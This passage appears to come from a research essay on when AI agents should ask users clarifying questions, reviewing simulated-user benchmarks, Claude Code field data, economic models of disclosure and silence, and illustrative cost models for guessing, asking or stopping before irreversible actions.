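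Some answers made no difference. Qwen 3 Coder sometimes asked which files to change, received the answer, and then searched the code for the same files anyway. It fixed 52% of the faults where it had asked for file locations and 55% of the others. Claude Sonnet 4 fixed 67% of the faults where it had asked and 61% of the others. The agents chose when to ask, so the two groups of faults may have differed in difficulty.

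*Asking What Matters* (2026), another study of software tasks, examines which questions a user can answer and which answers matter most, and uses both to train a model.

The simulated travelers in *UserBench* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) are less direct. GPT-4o plays a traveler with preferences about flights, hotels, cars and restaurants, and hints at one when the agent asks about the right subject. A traveler who wants a direct flight might say that her schedule is tight and she likes to spend little time in transit. If the conversation stalls for long enough, she volunteers a preference.

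When agents had to choose one option for each part of the trip, Claude 4 Sonnet learned the most about these travelers. It drew out 26% of their preferences by asking, and they volunteered another 8%. GPT-4o learned less but chose slightly better trips, averaging 0.33 to Claude's 0.31, where 1 is the best available trip. So the agents were poor at asking, and learning more did not always lead to better choices.

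### An answer on file

*Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023), an early proposal to have models interview people about how they want a task done, noted that people lack perfect introspection. Most later tests nonetheless use simulated users with perfect introspection, at least about the task at hand.

If the physiotherapist were one of them, a file would list her color as terracotta, and she would say so as soon as the agent asked. The miller would tell any carrier that his mill had stopped. The bicycle buyer would tell the agent that she could pay $400, even if it might pass this on to the seller.

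In the notation of the earlier sections, a person discloses if sG − R − p > c. A simulated user of this kind gains nothing by silence (R = 0), has no privacy to lose (p = 0), spends no effort on answering (c = 0), and already has the answer. Tests with such users therefore measure G, how much a good answer adds, when an answer is guaranteed. Measuring G is useful because there is no point in pressing someone for information that wouldn't improve the result, but these tests show the value of asking only under favorable conditions.

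The design is common. For example, *Ask Before You Optimize* (2026) gives an agent a business brief with a fixed set of facts withheld, then scores the agent on how many of the missing requirements it recovers before declaring itself ready.

A few tests allow for users who have no answer. In *Clarify-Then-Search* (2026), a simulated user answers a model's question about a vague search request, and replies "unknown" if its hidden intent doesn't cover what was asked. Across 518 requests, 60% to 70% of questions got that reply, depending on the model. Questions about location got it most often, at 75% to 87%, and about half of Gemini's questions were about location.

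Those rates come from a user who always says when a question is irrelevant. A real person who had to name a city to proceed would probably name her own. The search would then leave out useful results from everywhere else, whereas answering "unknown" would have made the request no worse.

*AcCoRD* (2026) simulates shoppers and travelers who don't tell the agent everything about their preferences at the start. Each user has some preferences on which she would compromise and some that the agent can't satisfy. She mentions her flexibility only when the agent reports difficulty, and her second choice only when it reports that the first is unavailable. A real shopper might do this strategically, because if she names her second choice too early, the agent may never offer her the first. The simulated shopper is only following a rule, and she would be no worse off if she broke it. To study strategic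 silence properly, researchers would have to give her a reason to doubt the agent.

### Vague, contradictory and impatient users

Other researchers have made the simulated user worse at answering. In *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026), Ta, Nguyen and colleagues gave models questions with several possible meanings, one of which the user had in mind. A model could ask the user up to five clarifying questions before choosing a meaning. The table shows how two models did with three kinds of user.

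| Model | Simulated user | Found the right meaning | Average number of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | Cooperative | 71.1% | 1.1 |
| | Vague | 67.1% | 2.0 |
| | Contradictory | 67.1% | 2.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Cooperative | 77.5% | 1.6 |
| | Vague | 77.4% | 2.0 |
| | Contradictory | 76.9% | 2.5 |

Bad answers therefore increase the number of questions these models ask more than the number of mistakes they make. One likely reason is that even the contradictory user has a definite meaning in mind from a short list, so a model that keeps asking can usually work it out. Repeated questions would not make someone with no meaning in mind any clearer. Ta and colleagues warn that their simulated personas can't fully capture how people behave.

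Asking more questions also doesn't guarantee better results. With cooperative users, K2-Think V2 asked about four questions per conversation and found the right meaning 74% of the time, while Gemini 3.1 Pro asked 1.4 and found it 84% of the time. K2-V2 almost never asked and was right 39% of the time.

Ta and colleagues subtract a penalty for each conversation from a model's score, which lowers K2-Think V2's score sharply. The penalty depends on how much the assistant writes, not on how long the user takes to reply. Asking "What would persuade your board?" therefore adds very little to the penalty, even if the user needs all afternoon to answer.

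Asking questions can even make results worse. Bao, Zhang and colleagues tested this in *Drift-Bench* (2026) with five kinds of simulated user, including an "avoidant" one who hesitates to give details and a "dependent" one who keeps asking what the agent would recommend. Faulty instructions cut agents' performance by about 40%. Being able to ask questions helped agents working in operating systems and databases, which they could inspect, but hurt agents working through outside services whose inner workings they couldn't see. Bao and colleagues think the extra conversation overloaded the agents. The simulated users all knew what they had originally wanted and could guide the agent toward it, so this harm didn't come from users who had no answer.

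A follow-up by Zhang, Chao and colleagues, *Beyond Oracle Communication* (2026), gives the user limited patience. Each question uses some of it, and a rejected proposal uses more. When too little is left, the agent has to act on what it knows. The user may also change her mind without saying so, sometimes because a question made her reconsider. The table gives the percentage of tasks agents completed with a user who answers in a "rational" style. "Just Ask" and "Belief Graph" are two published clarification methods.

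| | Online shopping | Retail | Airline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 52.5 | 49.9 | 46.6 |
| Just Ask | 54.8 | 67.6 | 55.3 |
| Belief Graph | 45.6 | 62.3 | 51.1 |
| Best method tested | 58.0 | 71.6 | 59.5 |

In the retail and airline tasks the agent changes records, while in online shopping it searches for a product. Zhang and colleagues conclude that asking matters more when a mistake has more serious consequences. Their data also fit a simpler explanation, that an agent gains less from asking when it asks about the wrong things, whatever the consequences of a mistake. In retail tasks, 59% of Just Ask's questions were about something the user hadn't yet revealed, compared with only 36% in online shopping.

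Whether such gains are worthwhile depends on how much of the user's time each one takes. Suppose, for illustration, that Just Ask takes her two minutes per task. Over 100 shopping tasks, she would spend 200 minutes answering questions and gain about two extra successes, or nearly an hour and a half per success. Spending the same 200 minutes on retail tasks would gain her about 18, or 11 minutes per success.

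### Users who don't know what they want

The impatient user still knows what she wants. In *Beyond expert users* (2026), Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin simulated shoppers who don't know all of their own preferences. A first-time hiker, for example, can say what she would pay for boots. But she may have no view on tread depth until someone explains what it does, and she may not know which style she likes until she sees some.

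The simulated shopper has three kinds of preference. A question can bring out the first kind, but the second requires examples and the third requires an explanation. An agent talks to her for up to five turns and recommends five items. She then picks one, judging only by the preferences she has formed so far. The agent succeeds if she picks the item that a real customer bought or rated highly.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 94.3% when it received the shopper's full preferences at the start and 27.6% when it had to learn them in conversation. Unformed preferences explain only part of that drop, because five turns are also too few to ask about everything. Their effect is easier to isolate with GPT-5.2, whose score fell by about half, from 57.0% with shoppers who could answer any question to 27.7% with shoppers who sometimes needed an example or an explanation to answer.

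The agents adapted badly to such shoppers. Saracay and colleagues had told them about the three kinds of preference, yet none of the five models explained a technical feature without being asked. About a fifth of GPT-5.2's questions asked the shopper to confirm something she had already said clearly. Agents often showed examples but described them incompletely. When the researchers completed those descriptions, GPT-4.1 mini's average score rose from 36% to 46%.

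The shopper's ignorance also affected her final choice. For clothes, GPT-5.2 included the right item in its list 65% of the time, but the shopper picked it only 56% of the time. An agent can find what a shopper would want and still fail because she can't recognize it.

Saracay and colleagues checked their model against 25 people who imagined shopping for a sweater. For each of ten features, such as neckline and material, a participant could state a preference, ask for examples or ask for an explanation. No participant could immediately state a preference for all ten. Of those who asked for examples, 85% then gave an answer, as did 75% of those who asked for an explanation.

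This is good evidence that people often can't answer at once, but weaker evidence that help gives them real preferences. The researchers counted any answer that wasn't blank, so a participant who typed "blue" just to move on would have counted. No participant received a sweater and decided whether to keep it. The simulation is also limited because the shoppers' preferences, though unknown to them, are fixed in advance by a past purchase, so an agent can reveal a preference but can't create one. An agent that pushed a simulated shopper toward an arbitrary color would lose points, even though a real shopper might come to like that color.

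Kim, Lee and colleagues reached a similar result with writing and drawing in *DiscoverLLM* (2026). Their simulated user begins with a broad wish, such as a poem about an animal, and recognizes narrower ones, such as a pet and then a cat, when the assistant suggests them. The researchers instructed two small models to help users discover what they wanted. With this instruction, Llama 3.1 8B mainly asked questions the users couldn't answer, and its discovery score for drawings fell from 45.6% to 40.0%. Qwen3-8B offered concrete options instead, and its score for creative writing rose from 35.2% to 39.0%.

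They then trained models to do more of what worked and tested them with 75 crowdworkers on writing tasks. People using these models were more satisfied and finished sooner than people using other models. Of the studies here, this one comes closest to showing that the right kind of help benefits real people who haven't made up their minds. But people could be satisfied because the assistant found what they wanted or because it talked them into something. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that an assistant has more influence over people who begin with no direction.

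### How well do simulated users stand in for people?

Two studies compared simulated users with real ones on τ-bench, a widely used test of customer service agents. One of them, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), compared 451 people with 31 simulators and concluded that simulated users create an "easy mode" in which agents succeed too often. The simulated users also gave uniformly positive feedback, while people expressed dissatisfaction.

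Simulated users can also make agents look worse than they are. For *Lost in Simulation* (2026), Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, and found that simulated users made agents look better than they were on moderately difficult tasks but worse on hard ones. Simulated users also matched speakers of Indian English and African American English less closely than they matched others.

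An agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the user. In online shopping, Just Ask gained 2.3 points over not asking. These figures come from different tests, but they suggest that a small gain from asking could disappear or grow if a different model played the user.

Making simulated users less cooperative helps only if they behave in the ways being studied. *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (2025) drew on marketing research and real conversations to model users who ask for services that don't exist, wander off the subject, lose patience, or send badly worded messages. These behaviors are common and worth testing, but none describes a customer who understands the question, knows the answer and prefers not to give it.

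### Questions in real use

Records from working products don't rely on simulation. The largest published set is in Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which draws on about 500,000 sessions with the coding agent Claude Code. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It also asked more often than users interrupted it.

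This is very different from the models that asked about 2% or 5% of the time. Anthropic trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous, and the product has a planning mode that may encourage questions. An agent writing a program also has more chances to ask than a model answering a single question.

Anthropic used Claude to sort the reasons for stopping, and the most common were these:

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share of stops |
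|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To get diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To ask for passwords or other access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

Only about one stop in eight was for the kind of question that most benchmarks test. The most common reason for stopping was to offer options, and options also helped simulated users who couldn't answer open questions. Many other stops were for things a user can look up or hand over, such as a test result or a password. A penalty for silence would work well on those, but the user already has good reason to supply them.

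Users' interruptions suggest that Claude Code also failed to ask some questions it should have asked. Users interrupted to supply technical context or a correction in 32% of cases and to change the requirements in 5%. Anthropic warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask needlessly, and its figures can't show how often it does either.

Anthropic's figures also don't show what users did with the questions. One user may think for ten minutes about a choice between two approaches, another may pick whichever comes first, and a third may close the program and do the job herself, but each case counts as one stop. No published field data appear to record how often users skip an agent's questions, abandon a task because of them, or later reverse their answers.

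Zhang and colleagues come closest to measuring the consequences. They examined 16,596 sessions from an unnamed agent platform. Among the sessions on which their two AI judges strictly agreed, 23.7% showed some mismatch between what the user said and what she wanted. Sessions with a mismatch took more steps and received lower ratings on average. But harder tasks may cause both mismatches and low ratings, and we can't tell from these figures whether asking a question would have helped.

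These studies also don't test how real people respond when they are required to clarify a request. A company could test this by asking all its users the same question but letting only half of them skip it. It could then record how many in each group leave, and ask those who stay whether they would give the same answer again after seeing the finished work. The benchmarks would score every answer from the group that couldn't skip as recovered information, even if someone typed "blue" only to get past the question.

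## How can an asker tell refusal from ignorance, and what should it do next?

Suppose an AI agent asks a user for her maximum budget and she leaves the box empty. She may have a figure she would rather keep to herself, or she may never have thought of one. Promising to keep the figure secret might persuade her to share it in the first case but would be no use in the second, so it would help the agent to know which is true.

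Economists argue that silence can reveal what a person knows. This argument works well for a seller who withholds a test result, but much less well for a user who leaves a box blank.

### Why silence can give a seller away

*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) models a salesman who knows more about his product than the buyer does. He has several pieces of data about its quality and may report or conceal any of them, but he can't lie about them, perhaps because the buyer can test the product or the law punishes false advertising. The better the buyer thinks the product is, the more she buys and the higher his commission.

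Suppose that everyone selling a used bicycle has a mechanic's report that rates it good, fair or poor. The ratings are equally common, and buyers would pay $300 for a bicycle they knew was rated good, $200 for one rated fair and $100 for one rated poor. Showing the report costs nothing.

If nobody shows a report, buyers pay the average, $200. The owner of a good bicycle can get more by showing his report, so he shows it. Buyers now know that a silent seller has a fair or a poor bicycle, and they offer him only $150. That gives the owner of a fair bicycle a reason to show his report too. Only owners of poor bicycles still stay silent. Buyers can work this out, so they pay a silent seller $100, the same as if he had shown his poor report.

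Economists call this process unraveling. Milgrom proved that in his model the salesman discloses everything that matters to the buyer, as long as she takes account of whatever he reports. Being vague doesn't help him, because if he says that the product "meets or exceeds" a standard, she may infer that it does not exceed it by much. Grossman (1981) made essentially the same argument in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*.

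Milgrom points out that the result depends on a strong assumption. The buyer can check each fact and the salesman's statement that he has reported everything he knows, so she can always tell when he is holding something back. Milgrom suggested relaxing this assumption by making it uncertain how many facts the salesman has, but did not pursue the idea.

### Sellers with nothing to show

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why company managers withhold facts such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without changing the firm's future earnings. His answer, as Smith explains in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, is that investors can't be sure a manager has any news. A manager without news can't prove it, so a manager with bad news can stay silent and be mistaken for one who has none.

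Suppose that 40 of every 100 sellers in the bicycle market never had their bicycles inspected, and that their bicycles are as good as the others on average.

| Seller | Number in 100 | Average value | What he does | Price he gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has a good report | 20 | $300 | Shows it | $300 |
| Has a fair report | 20 | $200 | Shows it | $200 |
| Has a poor report | 20 | $100 | Stays silent | $167 |
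| Has no report | 40 | $200 | Has nothing to show | $167 |

Buyers pay $167 for a bicycle whose seller shows no report, because that is what these bicycles are worth on average. An owner who hides a poor report gains $67, while each seller who has no report loses $33 because buyers suspect he is hiding a poor one.

The market doesn't unravel the rest of the way because, if every owner of a poor bicycle showed his report, buyers would conclude that silent sellers had no report and would pay them $200. The owners of poor bicycles would then go back to hiding their reports. Smith finds the same pattern in a general version with three levels of quality, where the two better types disclose and the worst type hides.

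If only one seller in 100 lacks a report, that is enough for the 33 with poor bicycles to stay silent, although each gains only about $3 by doing so.

A buyer who meets a silent seller in the market above can infer a one-in-three chance that he is hiding a bad report. She can't tell from his silence whether he actually is. To find out, she needs other evidence, such as the mechanic's list of inspected bicycles.

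Unraveling also stops early if disclosure is costly. Suppose again that every seller has a report, but showing it costs $60. The owner of a good bicycle still shows his, because he nets $240. The owner of a fair one would net $140, less than the $150 he gets by staying silent. A silent seller may therefore have either a fair bicycle or a poor one.

### What people did in an experiment

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested the theory with a simple laboratory game. A sender had private information and could disclose it to a receiver or withhold it. The theory predicts that senders will disclose nearly everything, but in the experiment they disclosed favorable information and withheld the unfavorable.

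The senders seem to have had good reason to withhold information. How much they withheld was closely related to how they expected receivers to react, and on average their expectations were accurate. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they had repeated feedback. In the bicycle market, such a buyer might keep paying silent sellers $150 even when all of them had poor bicycles, and a seller would then gain $50 by hiding a poor report.

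So even when every silent person has something to hide, the other side may not notice. The finding about feedback is encouraging for an asker that deals with the same people many times and later learns what their silence concealed, but an agent rarely learns this. If a user skips the budget question and accepts a $180 room, the agent still doesn't know whether she had a figure in mind.

Penalties don't necessarily help either. Dye's *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* models a seller who owes the buyer damages if he knew an estimate of the asset's value and didn't disclose it. The seller discloses less often when the damages rise or when he is more likely to be caught.

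The bicycle example suggests a reason for this surprising result. Suppose buyers catch half of the sellers who hide poor reports and make them refund the overpayment. A bicycle offered without a report now comes with some chance of a refund, so buyers pay $180 for it instead of $167. A seller whose report values his bicycle at $175 would have shown the report when bicycles without one sold for $167, but now he hides it. The refunds from sellers with the worst reports have raised the price that sellers with middling reports can get by staying silent.

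This effect depends on the buyer receiving the damages. A miller who stays silent under the rule in *Hadley* pays nobody a penalty and only forgoes compensation for unforeseeable losses, so the result does not directly apply to him.

### Reading a user's silence

Unraveling requires facts that the informed person can prove and that everyone ranks in the same order. A user's preferences usually meet neither condition. She can't prove that she would pay up to $200 for a room in Lyon. It is also unclear whether a high figure is good or bad news, since it might get her a better room or the same room at a higher price. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) treats uncertainty about what the audience prefers as a reason not to disclose.

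An agent that read silence with Milgrom's skepticism could harm a user who had never thought about price. It might assume that anyone with a small budget would have said so, and book a suite that the user would then have to pay for.

The agent could ask whether the user is undecided or would rather not say. But a user who is hiding a figure can say "I haven't decided," and the agent can't prove otherwise, just as buyers can't tell a hidden report from a missing one. Declining openly can also reveal information. A manager who declines to explain an absence tells her assistant that there is an explanation she doesn't want to give.

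That is a reason to offer one button that covers both "not sure" and "rather not say." A person with a secret can then press it without revealing that they have one. The agent loses a little information, but that information was unreliable.

A better way to learn the cause is to change one of the conditions that might be keeping her silent. If the agent says it will search only fixed-price listings and she then names a figure, she was probably worried about haggling. If it shows her three rooms at different prices and she immediately picks one, she probably needed to see them first. Neither test is conclusive, because she may name a figure without knowing what rooms cost, or pick a room quickly to be done with the matter.

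Each test also requires another exchange with her, so it makes sense to begin with a step that helps whatever the cause, such as showing her the three rooms. A user without a budget can form a view by comparing them, and a user with a secret budget can choose one without revealing the most she would pay.

### Guessing, demanding and asking

Since the agent often can't identify the cause, it needs a policy that does reasonably well across everyone it serves. The following model is illustrative, and its numbers don't come from any study.

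Suppose an agent that guesses is wrong 40% of the time, and an error costs the user 100. A question costs her 5, whether or not she answers. Some users know what they want and are willing to say it, others know but withhold it, and the rest have no preference yet.

When the asker demands clarification, willing users answer correctly. Withholders abandon the task, which costs them 80. Users without a preference type something arbitrary, which is wrong half the time. The third policy is to ask the same question with a "not sure or rather not say" option and guess for anyone who chooses it. The table gives the expected cost per user.

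| Willing / withholding / unformed | Guess | Demand | Ask, then guess if necessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% / 15% / 25% | 40 | 29.5 | 21 |
| 20% / 40% / 40% | 40 | 57 | 37 |

In the first row, the loss from demanding an answer is 5 for the question, 12 for the withholders who leave (15% of 80) and 12.5 for the arbitrary answers (25% of 50). The loss from the optional question is 5 plus the loss from guessing for the other 40% of users, which comes to 16.

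Demanding an answer works better than guessing when most people are willing to answer. In the second row, most people are unwilling, and demanding an answer is worse than never asking.

The optional question is cheaper than the demand in both rows, and it is easy to see why. If *h* is the share of users who withhold and *u* the share with no preference, the demand costs more by

40*h* + 10*u*

A withholder who leaves loses 80, but she would have lost only 40 on average with a guess. The average loss from an arbitrary answer is 50, 10 more than from a guess.

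The second of these differences could easily reverse, because it assumes that no one without a preference would respond to the demand by thinking the question through. Some people would, as the physiotherapist did when her agent asked about online booking. In the first row, the demand becomes the cheapest policy if more than about two-thirds of the users without a preference would think of a good answer when pressed, but would take the way out if the agent offered it. This doesn't count the time they spend thinking.

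The accuracy of the guess matters even more. At the 12% error rate that language models averaged in Arbel and Hoffman's tests, guessing has an expected loss of 12 in this model. Asking first has an expected loss of 9.8 with the first mix of users and 14.6 with the second, so the agent gains little by asking in the first case and does better to guess in the second.

### If people take the easy way out

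The obvious objection to the third policy is that people who could answer may be tempted to use the skip button. A busy person with a definite budget may press "not sure" to save ten seconds and not realize this was a mistake until the agent books the wrong room.

With the first mix of users, the optional question is better than the demand unless more than 35% of the willing users skip it. If more than 79% of them skip it, the agent would do better to guess without asking. With the second mix, the optional question is better than the demand even if everyone skips it, because so many people would leave if the agent demanded an answer. But guessing without asking is better still once about 38% of the few willing users skip the question.

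Nobody appears to have published the skip rates that would settle this for real agents, but an agent can make careless skipping less likely by stating what it will do without an answer. For example, if it says "If you skip this, I'll look for rooms around $150," a user who would pay $400 has a reason to answer, and one who is happy with $150 can move on.

But $150 may then influence a user who had no figure in mind, as the social security numbers influenced the MBA students. For a question about price, the agent could describe its guess in words instead, such as "a mid-priced room near the venue."

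### Remedies for each kind of silence

A user who stays silent strategically, because she fears a seller will exploit her spending limit, can often safely give a range instead. Her answer to "Under $150, $150 to $300, or over $300?" is enough to narrow a hotel search and reveals less than her exact limit would. The agent can also publish a menu before it hears from her, as the carrier did with its two prices.

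Insisting on a complete answer can backfire. A Stanford Graduate School of Business page on research by Beyer and Dye describes this problem in rules that forbid companies to issue half-truths. A company that would have shared part of the truth may say nothing if it has to tell all of it.

An asker can learn from what a partial answer leaves out. Milgrom also considers a buyer who has time to hear only a few facts. The salesman gives her his best few, and she assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of these. An agent could ask a user for her three most important requirements. If she lists quiet and a desk but not a gym, the agent can reasonably treat the gym as less important, which is safer than assuming that she doesn't want one.

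When someone withholds information to protect privacy, the agent should ask a narrower question, limited to what would change its actions. If even that question is too intrusive, the agent can leave blanks for the person to fill in. For the lawyer who isn't allowed to say why her client wants to settle, it can draft the letter with spaces for the sum and the reasons, which she can add on her own computer. The draft will be less persuasive than one written with full knowledge, but the agent never learns the sum or the reasons.

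The same approach suits a patient filling in an insurance claim. She does the private part of the task herself and delegates the rest.

**Unformed preferences.** A user who can judge options only by seeing them needs to be shown some. For the physiotherapist, the agent could make a quick home page in two color schemes before building the rest of the site. It could also store the color in a single setting, so that changing it later takes a minute.

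When a mistake is easy to reverse, guessing can be better than asking. If a wrong color costs 10 to fix instead of 100, a guess costs 4 on average, less than the 5 it costs to ask. The agent should then choose a color and show her the result.

It should also have recorded "blue" as its own guess, so that it would check again before using the color on the appointment cards.

### When to refuse to continue

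Suppose the physiotherapist tells an agent to delete the records of former patients, and two folders might hold them. Nobody has a backup, so a wrong deletion can't be undone. The agent clearly shouldn't guess, but simply demanding that the physiotherapist pick a folder isn't much safer, because the answer may be arbitrary.

For the first mix of users, a fourth policy becomes attractive if the loss from an error rises to 1,000. The agent asks, then stops if the user says she isn't sure or would rather not say. This assumes she loses 80 when the agent stops, the same loss as for abandoning the task earlier.

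| Policy | Expected cost per user when an error costs 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Guess | 400 |
| Ask, then guess if necessary | 165 |
| Demand an answer | 142 |
| Ask, then stop if necessary | 37 |

It is now better to demand an answer than to ask an optional question and then guess, because people who withhold the answer walk away instead of suffering a serious mistake. But 125 of the 142 units of loss from the demand come from people who name a folder without knowing whether it is the right one.

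An agent that fails to get an answer should generally stop when the expected loss from guessing exceeds the loss from stopping. If 40% of guesses are wrong and the loss from stopping is 80, the agent should stop when the loss from a wrong guess is more than 200.

The figure of 37 depends on users admitting that they don't know. If answering "not sure" stops all the work, they have the same reason to type a folder name as they had when the agent demanded one. The agent can weaken that reason by holding back only the deletion, which is irreversible. It could still list the patients in each folder, copy the files that must stay and prepare the deletion, so the user loses little by checking first.

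It can also ask for something she can't supply without looking, such as the date of the most recent appointment in the folder she wants to delete. To answer, she has to open the folder, and if she finds last week's patients in it, she has probably chosen the wrong one. This kind of question works for facts the user can check, but it wouldn't help her find out which color she prefers.

### Terms that contracts leave open

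When buyers and sellers can't or won't settle a price at the start, the Uniform Commercial Code can supply a reasonable one. It also lets them agree that one of them will set the price later in good faith. Ben-Shahar (2009) argues in *A Bargaining Power Theory of Default Rules* that a missing term is often a sign of disagreement. The parties may have left out the price because each wanted a different one, not because they forgot it or thought it too expensive to draft.

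In such a case, a court can't find the price that both would have chosen, because there isn't one. In *Oglebay Norton v. Armco*, the price formula in a long-term contract for shipping iron ore stopped working. The court found that any rate between $5.00 and $7.44 a ton would be reasonable, and it ordered the two companies' chief executives to meet and mediate future prices.

Ben-Shahar proposes that courts fill gaps of this kind in favor of the party with more bargaining power, since that party would probably have gotten its way in a negotiation. He admits this looks unfair but thinks strong parties would contract around any other default.

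His simplest illustration is a parent who tells a child to mow the lawn without saying whether that includes the back yard. Since the parent has the authority to decide, the child should follow what the parent meant. This also lets the parent give short instructions.

An agent is much more like the child than like a court, because it doesn't have to divide a gain between two parties and can fill the gap with whatever its principal would want. But the example assumes that the parent had one meaning in mind. If she hadn't thought about the back yard, the child has no intention to follow and has to consider which mistake would be easier to fix, and grass left uncut today can still be cut tomorrow.

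Parties can also agree to settle a term later. In *Joseph Martin, Jr., Delicatessen v. Schumacher* (1981), a shop's lease let the tenant renew at a rent "to be agreed upon." The New York court held that this was too indefinite to enforce, so the tenant lost the renewal he had counted on. Ben-Shahar notes that courts increasingly enforce such agreements, but they then have to set the rent themselves.

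Postponing a decision is therefore safest when everyone knows what will happen if nobody decides. An agent could tell the physiotherapist that it will use gray for now and that it needs her decision by Friday, when the sign goes to the printer. If she hasn't replied by then, it can publish the website in gray and hold back the order for the sign, because she can change the website later but not a printed sign.

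### What developers tell their models

The largest AI developers' published rules for unclear requests come closer to weighing the downsides of asking and guessing than to demanding clarification. In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, OpenAI told its models to weigh the consequences of a wrong assumption against the time and effort a question would take from the user. The model should ask first if an error would be too serious or the request is extremely ambiguous. Otherwise, it should usually make its best guess and state its assumptions.

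In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to find the most plausible reading of what people want and to seek clarification when a request is genuinely ambiguous. Because waiting for a person can waste a lot of time on long autonomous tasks, Anthropic suggests that Claude pose the question while continuing with other work, and make choices that are clear and reversible. It says a pause is most likely to be worthwhile just before a destructive action.

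Written rules don't guarantee the behavior, and tests have found that many models seldom ask unless someone tells them to. But Anthropic's advice on long tasks is useful to an agent that can't tell why a user is silent. If the agent keeps working on steps the user can undo, it loses little whether she is hiding something, still deciding or away from her desk.
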